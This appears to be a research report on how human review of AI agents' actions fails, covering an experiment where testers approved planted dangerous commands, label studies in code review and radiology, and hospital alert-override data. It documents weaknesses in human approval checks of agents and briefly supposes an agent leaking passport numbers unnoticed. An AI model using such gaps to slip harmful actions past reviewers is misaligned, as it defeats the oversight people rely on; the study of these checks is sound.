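In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on people who approve an AI agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with a coding agent that kept asking for permission to run commands. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

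Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic then ran the same commands past the classifier it sells with the agent, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If the person and the classifier had both checked every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

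Testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This looks like alert fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved most quickly from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default for many customers. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, although users of the same agent also approve nearly every request in real work. Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier raised false alarms in this experiment. This matters because a reviewer who blocked everything would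 have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported earlier for the classifier came from a different set of actions.

The experiment also gives little direct evidence about which gate to use. It compared a person and a classifier judging the same commands. To compare gates, the vendor would have had to give some testers every request and others only the risky ones, then count how many dangerous commands each group stopped. The decline over a session suggests that testers who saw only risky requests would stop more. But even the testers who met the dangerous command early approved it about five times in six, so fewer requests may not be enough to make people read them.

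If the booking company's reviewers were no better than these testers, its consequence gate would prevent about $21,800 in losses a day instead of $96,000. Its type gate, with a random draw of 100 AI-made changes, would prevent about $3,000 instead of $13,140. The consequence gate's relative advantage would stay the same, because a lower detection rate reduces both figures in proportion. With either gate, the company would have more to gain from improving its reviews or adding an automatic check.

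Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Such a review could differ greatly from the one in the experiment, where testers clicked through dozens of requests with no reason to think that the next one was special. A senior engineer examining a single database change knows why it needs attention.

### Why people miss rare errors

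In each of those sessions, only one request was dangerous. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in laboratory experiments on *visual search*, in which people look for a target among other objects, and later experiments replicated it.

For comparison, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes radiologists who read a set of mammograms in which the researchers had greatly increased the proportion of cancers. These radiologists found a markedly larger share of the cancers than those who had first read the same images in routine screening, where cancer is rare, but they correctly cleared a markedly smaller share of the healthy women. Other differences could have contributed. For instance, the study's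 readers had no earlier images to compare, and their decisions affected nobody.

When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, and they may also need stronger evidence before they report anything. The second effect is important because changing how much evidence reviewers need doesn't make them better at telling errors from correct work. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious catches more errors but also blocks more correct work.

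In a standard model of such judgements, each change gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Suppose these impressions follow a bell curve for correct changes, and the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations for faulty ones. A reviewer who blocks everything above the midpoint between the two averages would catch 84% of the errors and block 16% of the correct changes. A reviewer who blocks only changes that look at least as wrong as the average faulty one would catch 50% of the errors and block 2% of the correct changes.

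Extra suspicion is worth having only when the stakes are high. If an AI-made change to the booking company's card-payment code has a 4% chance of a $100,000 error, and blocking correct work costs $500 each time, the suspicious reviewer is worth about $3,280 and the trusting one about $1,990. For a change to a help page, where an error costs $500, the suspicious reviewer loses the company about $60 and the trusting one about $1. These figures leave out the reviewer's time.

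Gates that select items likely to be wrong may therefore raise the detection rate, because they increase the share of errors among the items reviewed. In practice that increase can be small. Errors make up 3.2% of all the changes in the booking company's first example, 3.2% of the high-stakes ones and 4% of the AI-made ones. Even Meta's risk score, which separates risky changes from the rest far better, raised the share of incident-causing changes only from 0.17% to 0.9% at its 5% setting. Laboratory searches for visible objects cannot show how much an increase of that size would help reviewers.

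If people become less watchful as errors become rarer, reviewers of a reliable system could catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers did in the other experiments. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists wrong advice on 30% of the test mammograms, and half of the recommendations were wrong in the flawed set that some doctors in Pakistan received. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* that the high proportion of cancers in their study may have made their readers more vigilant.

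### Changing only the label

People who receive an item through a type gate know that AI produced it. Some researchers have isolated the effect of that knowledge by changing only the item's stated source. If the label made people check more effectively, a type gate would have an advantage that calculations based on stakes and error rates leave out.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. When some doubt remains, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

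How people act on labelled advice often differs from how they rate it. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 doctors diagnosed eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Human experts wrote all of it, but half of the doctors saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and the others as coming from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

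The doctors' accuracy varied greatly. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and almost as many gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays, 17% rejected both and 42% were wrong both times. The choice of reviewer may matter more than the label on the advice.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a later experiment with the same materials. Doctors diagnosed more accurately when the label attributed the advice to AI. All the advice was correct, so the label may have improved accuracy by making them more willing to follow it, whereas a type gate relies on reviewers being less willing to follow AI output.

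For software, the most relevant experiment is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). Its 385 participants reviewed code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. Some saw a label crediting the revision to a person, and others saw one crediting it to AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the surrounding code was harder to understand. A company might therefore gain more by asking for smaller, simpler changes than by labelling the AI-made ones.

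*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* supports the same conclusion. The AI label did not change the ratings given by its 447 Microsoft engineers or lead them to leave more comments. When a label gave the author's rank, they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure if it was attributed to a junior engineer instead of a very senior one, but they did not leave more comments on it. This is discouraging for gates based on rank, because the reviewers thought less of the junior engineers' code without apparently examining it more. However, the number of comments is only a rough measure of scrutiny, and the researchers did not report how many of the planted bugs each reviewer found.

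Reviewers sometimes spend longer on code that carries an AI label. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for one of the more complex ones. But the length of their eye jumps did not change, which suggests that they did not read more closely. One engineer reported soon giving up on distinguishing between the labelled and unlabelled code.

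The label in that experiment also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Some of the extra time may have come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time was useful.

Two experiments are more favourable to labels. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) found that people checked and repaired code better when they knew AI had written it. It had only 28 participants, all students according to Rahman and colleagues, and they were fixing code rather than deciding whether to approve it.

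The other is the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women's mammograms, after either an AI product or another radiologist had marked suspicious areas. The experiment randomly assigned the first reader and whether the second reader knew if it was AI or human. Second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. The paper's abstract attributes this gain to knowing that the first reader was AI, but the detailed results combine AI and human first readers. Knowing the source may therefore have helped with both kinds of first reader.

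Sossavi and colleagues also found that, after accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when AI had done that reading. This may be partly because some of the AI's mistakes were easy to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of its marks on benign lumps. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, seven when they knew the marks came from AI and six when they did not.

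These experiments give weak support to the idea that an AI label helps people catch errors. The two larger experiments that measured whether people accept wrong work, with 265 doctors and 385 code reviewers, found no clear effect. None of the experiments tested a working type gate, in which reviewers see AI-made items every day and know that human-made ones pass without their review. Repetition could reduce any extra attention the label attracts at first. The experiments also didn't compare an AI label with one that states the possible harm, such as "this command deletes customer records", which a consequence gate could show. Meta's experiment with warnings on its riskiest changes comes closest, but those changes also had an extra recommended reviewer.

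### A reason to check, and to doubt the check

Because of automation bias, people who work with AI often pass its errors on, so somebody else should check the result. But the second person may see the same output and accept it for the same reasons.

A second check adds less when it misses the same items as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only about 5% of those it let through. Some commands apparently look harmless to both people and software. Multiplying the two miss rates as if they were independent would therefore overestimate how much the second check adds, though only slightly in this case, because the testers caught so little.

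Automation bias is an argument for a type gate only if people are more easily misled by a machine than by a colleague. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labelled as coming from a machine or a person. This suggests that the danger lies in receiving a ready-made answer, whatever its source. A confident senior engineer who proposes the wrong deletion could mislead a colleague just as an agent could. This is a reason to check consequential work from any source, and to doubt any check in which the reviewer only has to agree.

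Having the reviewer form an opinion before seeing the machine's answer can make the second check more independent. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at a case themselves, while software may present its advice first. When the English screening readers worked without the AI, they found 71% of the cancers it missed. A first look on their own could be expected to preserve at most that rate, because they might still change their minds once they saw that the AI had marked nothing. An independent look also takes longer, and few companies could afford one for every item that an AI model produces, so it makes most sense for the few actions that could do serious harm.

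A reviewer can't judge a code change without seeing it, but they can decide beforehand what it should do. The booking company's second engineer could look up the number of closed accounts before reading the command to delete them, then compare that number with the number of records the command would remove. Seven of the 32 participants in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues did something similar when they treated the prompt as a statement of requirements and checked the code against it. That method finds code that departs from the prompt, but it would have missed the reversed date if the prompt had contained the same mistake. Comparing the number of records with the number of closed accounts would still have caught it.

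## Clinical trials of alerts and second readings allocated by risk

Most experiments on reviewers give everyone the same items and vary the advice or the label. A few hospital trials have instead changed which items a person must check and followed real patients. Two tested warnings about dangerous drug combinations, and another used an AI score to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

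### Choosing alerts for intensive care

Patients in intensive care take many drugs at once, and their kidneys and livers often work poorly. According to Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, between 46% and 90% of these patients receive drugs that could interact, about twice the rate on general wards. But staff monitor them continuously, so they can often notice a bad reaction and adjust the treatment in time. An interaction that would be dangerous at home may therefore be manageable in intensive care, where its harm is more reversible.

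The standard Dutch interaction database didn't reflect this difference, because it was designed for outpatients. Bakker and colleagues asked a panel of intensive-care doctors and hospital pharmacists to review the interactions, first in an online questionnaire and then at a meeting. An interaction warranted an alert if doctors should always avoid the combination or if the combination required more than the usual monitoring.

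*Arzneimittelinteraktionen bei kritisch Kranken* (Bellmann and Weiler, 2024), a German review of drug interactions in critically ill patients, gives examples of each. Carbapenem antibiotics reduce the level of the epilepsy drug valproate within 24 hours, so the doctor should choose a different class of antibiotic. Azole antifungals raise the levels of immunosuppressants, but the doctor can reduce the immunosuppressant dose and measure the levels closely. The thesis *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (Bakker, 2023) reports that the experts in the Dutch project judged 40% of the interactions they assessed to be irrelevant in intensive care.

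Bakker and colleagues tested the shorter list in nine Dutch intensive-care units, using a *stepped-wedge* design. All the units began under their existing arrangements, and each month one more unit, in random order, switched to the new alerts until all nine had them. The researchers could then compare patients treated before and after a switch, and units that had switched with units that had not. They chose this design because five of the units already used interaction alerts, and they thought it unethical to remove those to create a control group.

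Most of the data on the new alerts come from later months, so if prescribing was improving anyway, this design could overstate the alerts' effect. The researchers thought the trial was short enough to limit this risk.

The trial included 9,887 patients admitted between September 2018 and September 2019. They received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new alerts and 35.6 without them. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% interval, 5% to 18%), less than the 20% the researchers had hoped for.

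A count of drug combinations does not show how carefully staff handled the combinations they gave. A patient may need both drugs, and the right response is then to order extra blood tests or reduce a dose. The researchers therefore also planned to search patients' records for these precautions. Bakker reports that monitoring improved and that patients spent less time in intensive care. These results matter more to patients than the number of combinations, although many other things affect length of stay. As Bellmann and Weiler note, not every potential interaction causes harm, so a 12% fall in combinations need not mean 12% fewer injuries.

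The 12% is the combined effect of several changes, and the contribution of removing alerts could be much smaller. In the five units that already had alerts, prescribers may have paid more attention to serious alerts once the trivial ones had gone. The other four had no interaction alerts before the trial, so in those units the trial compared a short list of alerts with none. All nine units also received training and two reports comparing their use of risky combinations with that of the other units.

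A newer intensive-care trial, listed on the registry site Syfrah, is designed to measure the effect of the alerts more directly. Its software produces about 30 alerts a day in each unit, and study clinicians screen them and pass on about five. The researchers will compare how often the treating team acts when it sees an alert with how often it acts when the alert is withheld. The comparison matters because staff may notice many of the problems without help.

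### When waiting does harm

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed, so the pair is a very strong candidate for a consequence gate. Brian Strom, who led a trial of a stronger alert for this pair, told Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre, that it was one of "the very, very few" interactions shown to matter.

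In August 2006, Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. One group got a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The other group kept the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

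| | Nearly hard stop | Existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

By that measure the block was four times as effective. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, the antibiotic for two of them and warfarin for the other two. According to Penn Medicine, none came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the trial, because the block seemed so obviously better that using the existing system on the control patients would be unethical.

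The researchers' measure would count it as a success whether a clinician avoided a mistake or gave up on a necessary treatment. Penn Medicine said that about 300 patients a year at its hospitals received both drugs, and that this was sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV.

The nearly hard stop deterred about 44 more orders per 100 alerts than the existing system did. If 90 of every 100 blocked orders were mistakes and the other ten were necessary, and the stop deterred both kinds at the same rate, it would prevent about 40 mistakes and delay about four necessary treatments. It would then do more good than harm as long as delaying a necessary treatment was less than nine times as harmful as giving a mistaken combination. If only half the orders were mistakes, the delay would have to be less harmful than the mistaken combination.

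Under the same assumption, a stronger block would not change that comparison, because it would prevent more mistakes and delay more necessary treatments in the same proportion. A block improves only if it lets necessary orders through more easily than mistaken ones. When the results came out, the hospitals were having a pharmacist call when someone ordered both drugs, so that they could discuss the particular patient. But this resembles the system that stopped only 13.5% of orders in the trial, so the hospitals avoided the delays by accepting a much weaker check.

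A consequence gate therefore has to account for both the harm from a wrong action that goes ahead and the harm from delaying a right one. The formula for the value of a review includes the harm from delay in the cost *c*, which the booking company set at $150 for a change to its card-payment code. That figure is reasonable on an ordinary day. But if customers cannot pay and the company is losing $500 a minute, a ten-minute review of the repair costs $5,000 and averts an expected loss of only $2,400.

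In that situation the company should probably let the on-call engineer release the repair at once and have a colleague check it immediately afterwards. Deleting closed accounts is different, because the company loses almost nothing by waiting until tomorrow. A mistake in either action could do serious harm, so a gate based only on that harm would delay both.

### One radiologist or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could identify the women whose mammograms needed two readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

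Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

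About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% less work, close to the 44% reduction the trial measured.

The main risk was that radiologists would miss more cancers, so the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between rounds or within two years of the last round. If the software had withheld second readings from the wrong women, there should have been more interval cancers. The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

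| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Sensitivity*, called the detection rate in review, is the share of all these cancers that screening found. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

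MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new method met the criterion because the top of that interval is just below 1.20.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference in interval cancers, which news reports often describe as a 12% reduction, was not statistically significant. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial is good evidence that the programme could save nearly half the reading work without a large increase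 in missed cancers, but weaker evidence that it reduced missed cancers.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping patients.

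Some evidence suggests that the extra cancers were worth finding. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that most were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity for *in-situ* cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Kristina Lång, the senior researcher, told Allegretto that the team would also study the next screening round.

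The team had checked the method's safety before the final results. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. This indicated that detection had not fallen, though it did not prove an improvement. Interval cancers took longer to count because the researchers had to wait for women to develop symptoms or return for screening.

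### What the score measured

The AI score estimated how likely a woman was to have cancer but not how much harm a missed cancer would do, so a slow-growing tumour and an aggressive one could get the same score. In the formula for the value of a review, the score is closer to the chance of error *p* than to the loss *L*, because a reader can miss a cancer only if one is present. Leaving out the loss matters less in screening, where a missed cancer is usually serious, than at the booking company, where one error can cost 200 times as much as another.

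Besides changing the number of readers, MASAI showed radiologists the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas, according to the registry text on BiotechHunter's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*. Radiologists might have noticed a tumour because of a mark, or searched harder because of a score of 10. To measure how much of the gain came from better use of the second reader, the trial would have needed a group whose readers saw no marks or scores, and another in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks.

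Other studies suggest that the marks helped. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review that pooled many studies, separates three ways of using the software:

- **AI decides how much human reading an image gets.** Detection was about the same as before, at 1.02 times the usual rate (95% interval 0.98 to 1.07), and programmes called back 11% fewer women.
- **AI replaces one of the human readers.** Detection was again about the same, at 0.98 times the usual rate (0.92 to 1.05).
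- **AI marks the image while one person reads it.** Detection was 1.31 times the usual rate, but the interval ran from 0.90 to 1.91 and only two American studies contributed.

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because each study had set its cutoff to keep detection at the programme's previous level.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which the cancer detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, an increase of 13.8%. One radiologist read each mammogram in either case, so this gain cannot have come from reallocating second readings. The corresponding gain in MASAI was 29%. The programmes differed in too many ways to subtract one figure from the other, but the AI's marks may well have produced much of MASAI's gain in detection while its risk score produced the saving in work.

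Marks can also do harm. In the English experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found fewer of the cancers that the software had failed to mark. This could have happened in MASAI too, but any such losses were too small to push the overall rate of interval cancers above the limit. Lång's team is now running the software on mammograms from the control group to compare how radiologists performed with and without AI on women with similar scores.

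Another hospital might not get the same results, because the MASAI trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

### Comparing the two gates directly

None of these trials compared allocating review by component type with allocating it by consequence, and none could have, because the items did not differ by component type. Clinicians wrote all the drug orders, and every mammogram came from the same kind of machine. Allocating review by type would have sent either all of a trial's items to review or none.

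*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Detection was 1.04 times the usual rate, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.09. This is useful evidence about who can do a second reading, but it doesn't help decide which items need one.

A direct comparison would need people and AI to produce the same kind of work, and each gate would need the same number of reviewer hours. The booking company could run one on its code changes. It would be better to assign whole teams to a gate than individual changes, perhaps by moving one team at a time from one gate to the other, as the Dutch hospitals did with their alerts. If each change were assigned at random, the same reviewers would see items from both gates in one queue, and any effect of the gate on their attention would disappear. The trial would also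 have to measure losses, not just the errors that reviewers catch.

The size of such a trial can be estimated from MASAI, whose control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The Meta data that Abreu and colleagues used had about 1.7 serious incidents per 1,000 code changes. A company with a similar incident rate would therefore need roughly 100,000 changes to get a result as precise as MASAI's, which was compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

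At 1,000 changes a day, the booking company would reach that number in a little over three months. In practice it would need longer, because changes by the same team resemble one another and so provide less information than independent ones. Losses also vary much more than incident counts. A single leak of customer records could cost more than all the other incidents together, and it might happen under either gate by chance.

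### What carries over to AI agents

The Dutch trial gives some support to having an agent's actions rated by people who know the setting. A command that deletes a database is dangerous on the booking company's live system but harmless on a test copy that a script rebuilds every night.

But the Dutch experts had a much easier task than a company rating an AI agent's actions. They could rate known pairs of drugs one at a time, and the software could recognise each pair from its product codes. An AI agent can write a command that nobody has seen before, so the company also needs a way to judge unlisted actions, which the trial did not test.

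In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians gave up far more orders when overriding the block was inconvenient, which suggests that the effort needed to approve an action can matter a great deal. The booking company could require engineers to approve an agent's deletion by typing the number of records to be deleted instead of clicking a button. This would make them look at the number, but it might also lead them to put off deletions that the law requires, so the company would have to track how long correct actions wait as well as how many wrong ones it stops. Engineers may also have little idea why an agent chose a command, whereas the clinicians knew why they had ordered the drug.

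MASAI supports a more limited change than many companies make. Even the women with the lowest scores had a radiologist read their mammograms, and Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI. A typical gate for AI agents lets low-risk actions run with no human review, as the booking company's consequence gate does for 950 of its 1,000 daily changes. MASAI's results could support using one reviewer instead of two for lower-risk changes, but the trial did not test removing the only reviewer.

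A risk score for agents would probably also need more frequent checks, because the vendor may update the underlying model several times a year and each update could change the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

Finally, the Swedish researchers could count many of the cancers that screening missed, because the women later became ill or had another mammogram. Some of an agent's mistakes also surface later, as when a customer complains about a double charge. But if an agent copies passport numbers to a public folder, the company may never find out, and researchers who relied on reported incidents would count the action as safe.

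## Hospital records of alerts, overrides and double checks

Prescribing software can log every alert and what the prescriber did next, so hospitals have years of records on how people treat warnings in ordinary work. These records help test one of the main arguments for a consequence gate, that people pay more attention to warnings if they see fewer of them and each concerns something serious. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because hospitals often change several things at once, but it covers tens of thousands of decisions.

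### What an override rate can mean

Override rates are usually high. In 2020, doctors on the wards of a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

Determining whether overrides are justified requires reviewing the patients' cases. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues, 2022), two specialist physicians assessed the records of 274 patients aged 65 or over at two Swedish health centres. The software had raised 405 interaction alerts. The physicians judged that 35 of them merited further action before the patient's next regular visit. A doctor who acted on only those 35 would have correctly overridden 91% of the alerts.

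| Class of alert | Alerts | Alerts that merited action |
|---|---|---|
| B: importance uncertain or variable | 199 | 0 |
| C: important, but manageable by changing the dose or timing | 197 | 31 (16%) |
| D: avoid the combination | 9 | 4 (44%) |

The severity classes helped sort the alerts. Switching off class B would have removed half of them without losing any that merited action. Alerts in class D, the gravest, were the most likely to need action, but there were only nine of them, and a clinic that kept only that class would have lost 31 of the 35 useful alerts.

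These figures may understate the software's value because the patients' own doctors had seen the same alerts, and an earlier warning may have prompted a blood test or a change in timing that left nothing more to do. The alerts were also hard to judge. When the two physicians assessed them separately, they disagreed about 56, more than the 35 they eventually agreed needed action.

An override can also be right when the doctor makes it but become wrong later if the promised monitoring doesn't happen. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals and judged 68% of them appropriate. In 121 of these appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as the alert recommended, but the records showed that only 43 of those patients were monitored. Wright,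 McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, point out that prescribers must act on such promises after the alert has closed, unless they can do so within the alert itself. For example, the software could offer to order the blood test during the override.

Slight and colleagues sampled the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the share of bad overrides among all prescribers may be lower than 32%. The hospitals had also spent years removing unimportant alerts from this system. Prescribers overrode about 60% of the alerts that remained, a far smaller share than in the Saudi hospital. Some of those overrides still exposed patients to serious risks such as dangerously low blood pressure.

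### An acceptance rate of 100%

The best-known support for fewer, more severe alerts comes from Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. They compared 71,350 alerts at two American teaching hospitals over a year. Both hospitals used the same interaction-checking service, but only one displayed alerts differently by severity. Prescribers there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital.

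The 100% figure doesn't show whether doctors paid attention to the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital, because those alerts were hard stops. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) explains that the doctor could not continue with the order, so even a doctor who never read the warning would have "accepted" it. The paper also reports that these alerts made up only 0.2% of the total, which would be about 64 of the hospital's 31,876 alerts.

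The comparison shows that a block can stop many orders that prescribers would otherwise have placed, but it can't show how many were mistakes. This matters because the hard stop in the Philadelphia trial delayed treatment that some patients needed.

The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative because prescribers could still override them. They accepted 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide summarising the results, suggests that the tiered hospital's prescribers had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. But Patient Safety Solutions says the other hospital's alerts did not interrupt doctors at all. If that is right, the tiered hospital may have done better mainly because its alerts demanded a response, rather than because there were fewer of them. The hospitals may also have differed in their patients,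 staff and habits.

### Switching off the lesser alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

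A prescriber could see several alerts in one window and had to accept or override them together. The researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one alert to find out which kind of alert prescribers were responding to.

| Kind of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
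| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9% after intermediate alerts were removed, but prescribers still overrode 96% of the remaining alerts, all of which were officially severe. The increase may not reflect any change in behaviour, because the earlier figure combines severe and intermediate alerts, which the researchers could not separate. If there had been just as many severe alerts before the change, and prescribers had already accepted 3.9% of them, accepting about 1.5% of the intermediate alerts would have produced the overall figure of 2.1%. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the average even if nobody read the severe ones more carefully. The researchers acknowledge that a comparison of severe alerts alone might have found no difference.

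The hospital had also hoped that prescribers would pay more attention to its other warnings, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts did not change and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. A simple account of alert fatigue would predict a rise. The fall is unexplained and could have come from changes in staff or in the mix of orders.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later made a similar change and tracked the severe alerts separately. In March 2016 it switched off the least severe interaction alerts in its outpatient clinics, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of the middle tier rose from 6.9% to 9.2%. Because each comparison covers a single tier, removing the easy-to-ignore alerts from the average cannot explain the increases. Showing fewer alerts seems to have helped, but prescribers still overrode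 about seven in eight of the most severe ones.

A much larger change had occurred at the same hospital in 2015, when it replaced its own prescribing software with a commercial system. The old system had blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required a reason for overriding alerts in the middle tier and displayed the rest without interrupting prescribers. The new one interrupted prescribers for all three tiers and let them dismiss a whole batch of alerts with one click. Interruptions from drug interaction alerts rose from about two to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of alerts for amlodipine and simvastatin, a common combination in the middle tier, fell from 20.6% to 5.8%.

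Since the drugs were the same, a longer list of trivial interactions cannot fully explain that fall. The new alerts also appeared later, when the doctor had done most of the work of ordering and was about to sign. A company that adds an approval step for dangerous actions should therefore consider when requests appear and how easily someone can dismiss them, as well as how many there are.

### Why a severe label may not earn attention

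*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that prescribers at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium overrode 88.2% of alerts for "very severe" drug interactions. Doctors and pharmacists had reviewed the interactions in a commercial database and chosen which ones to give that label. The alerts were rare, with 38,409 in two years among 4.2 million prescriptions, or about one in 110. To override one, a prescriber had to type a reason and confirm it with a password. Rarity, severity and the effort of overriding were apparently not enough to make prescribers heed most of these alerts.

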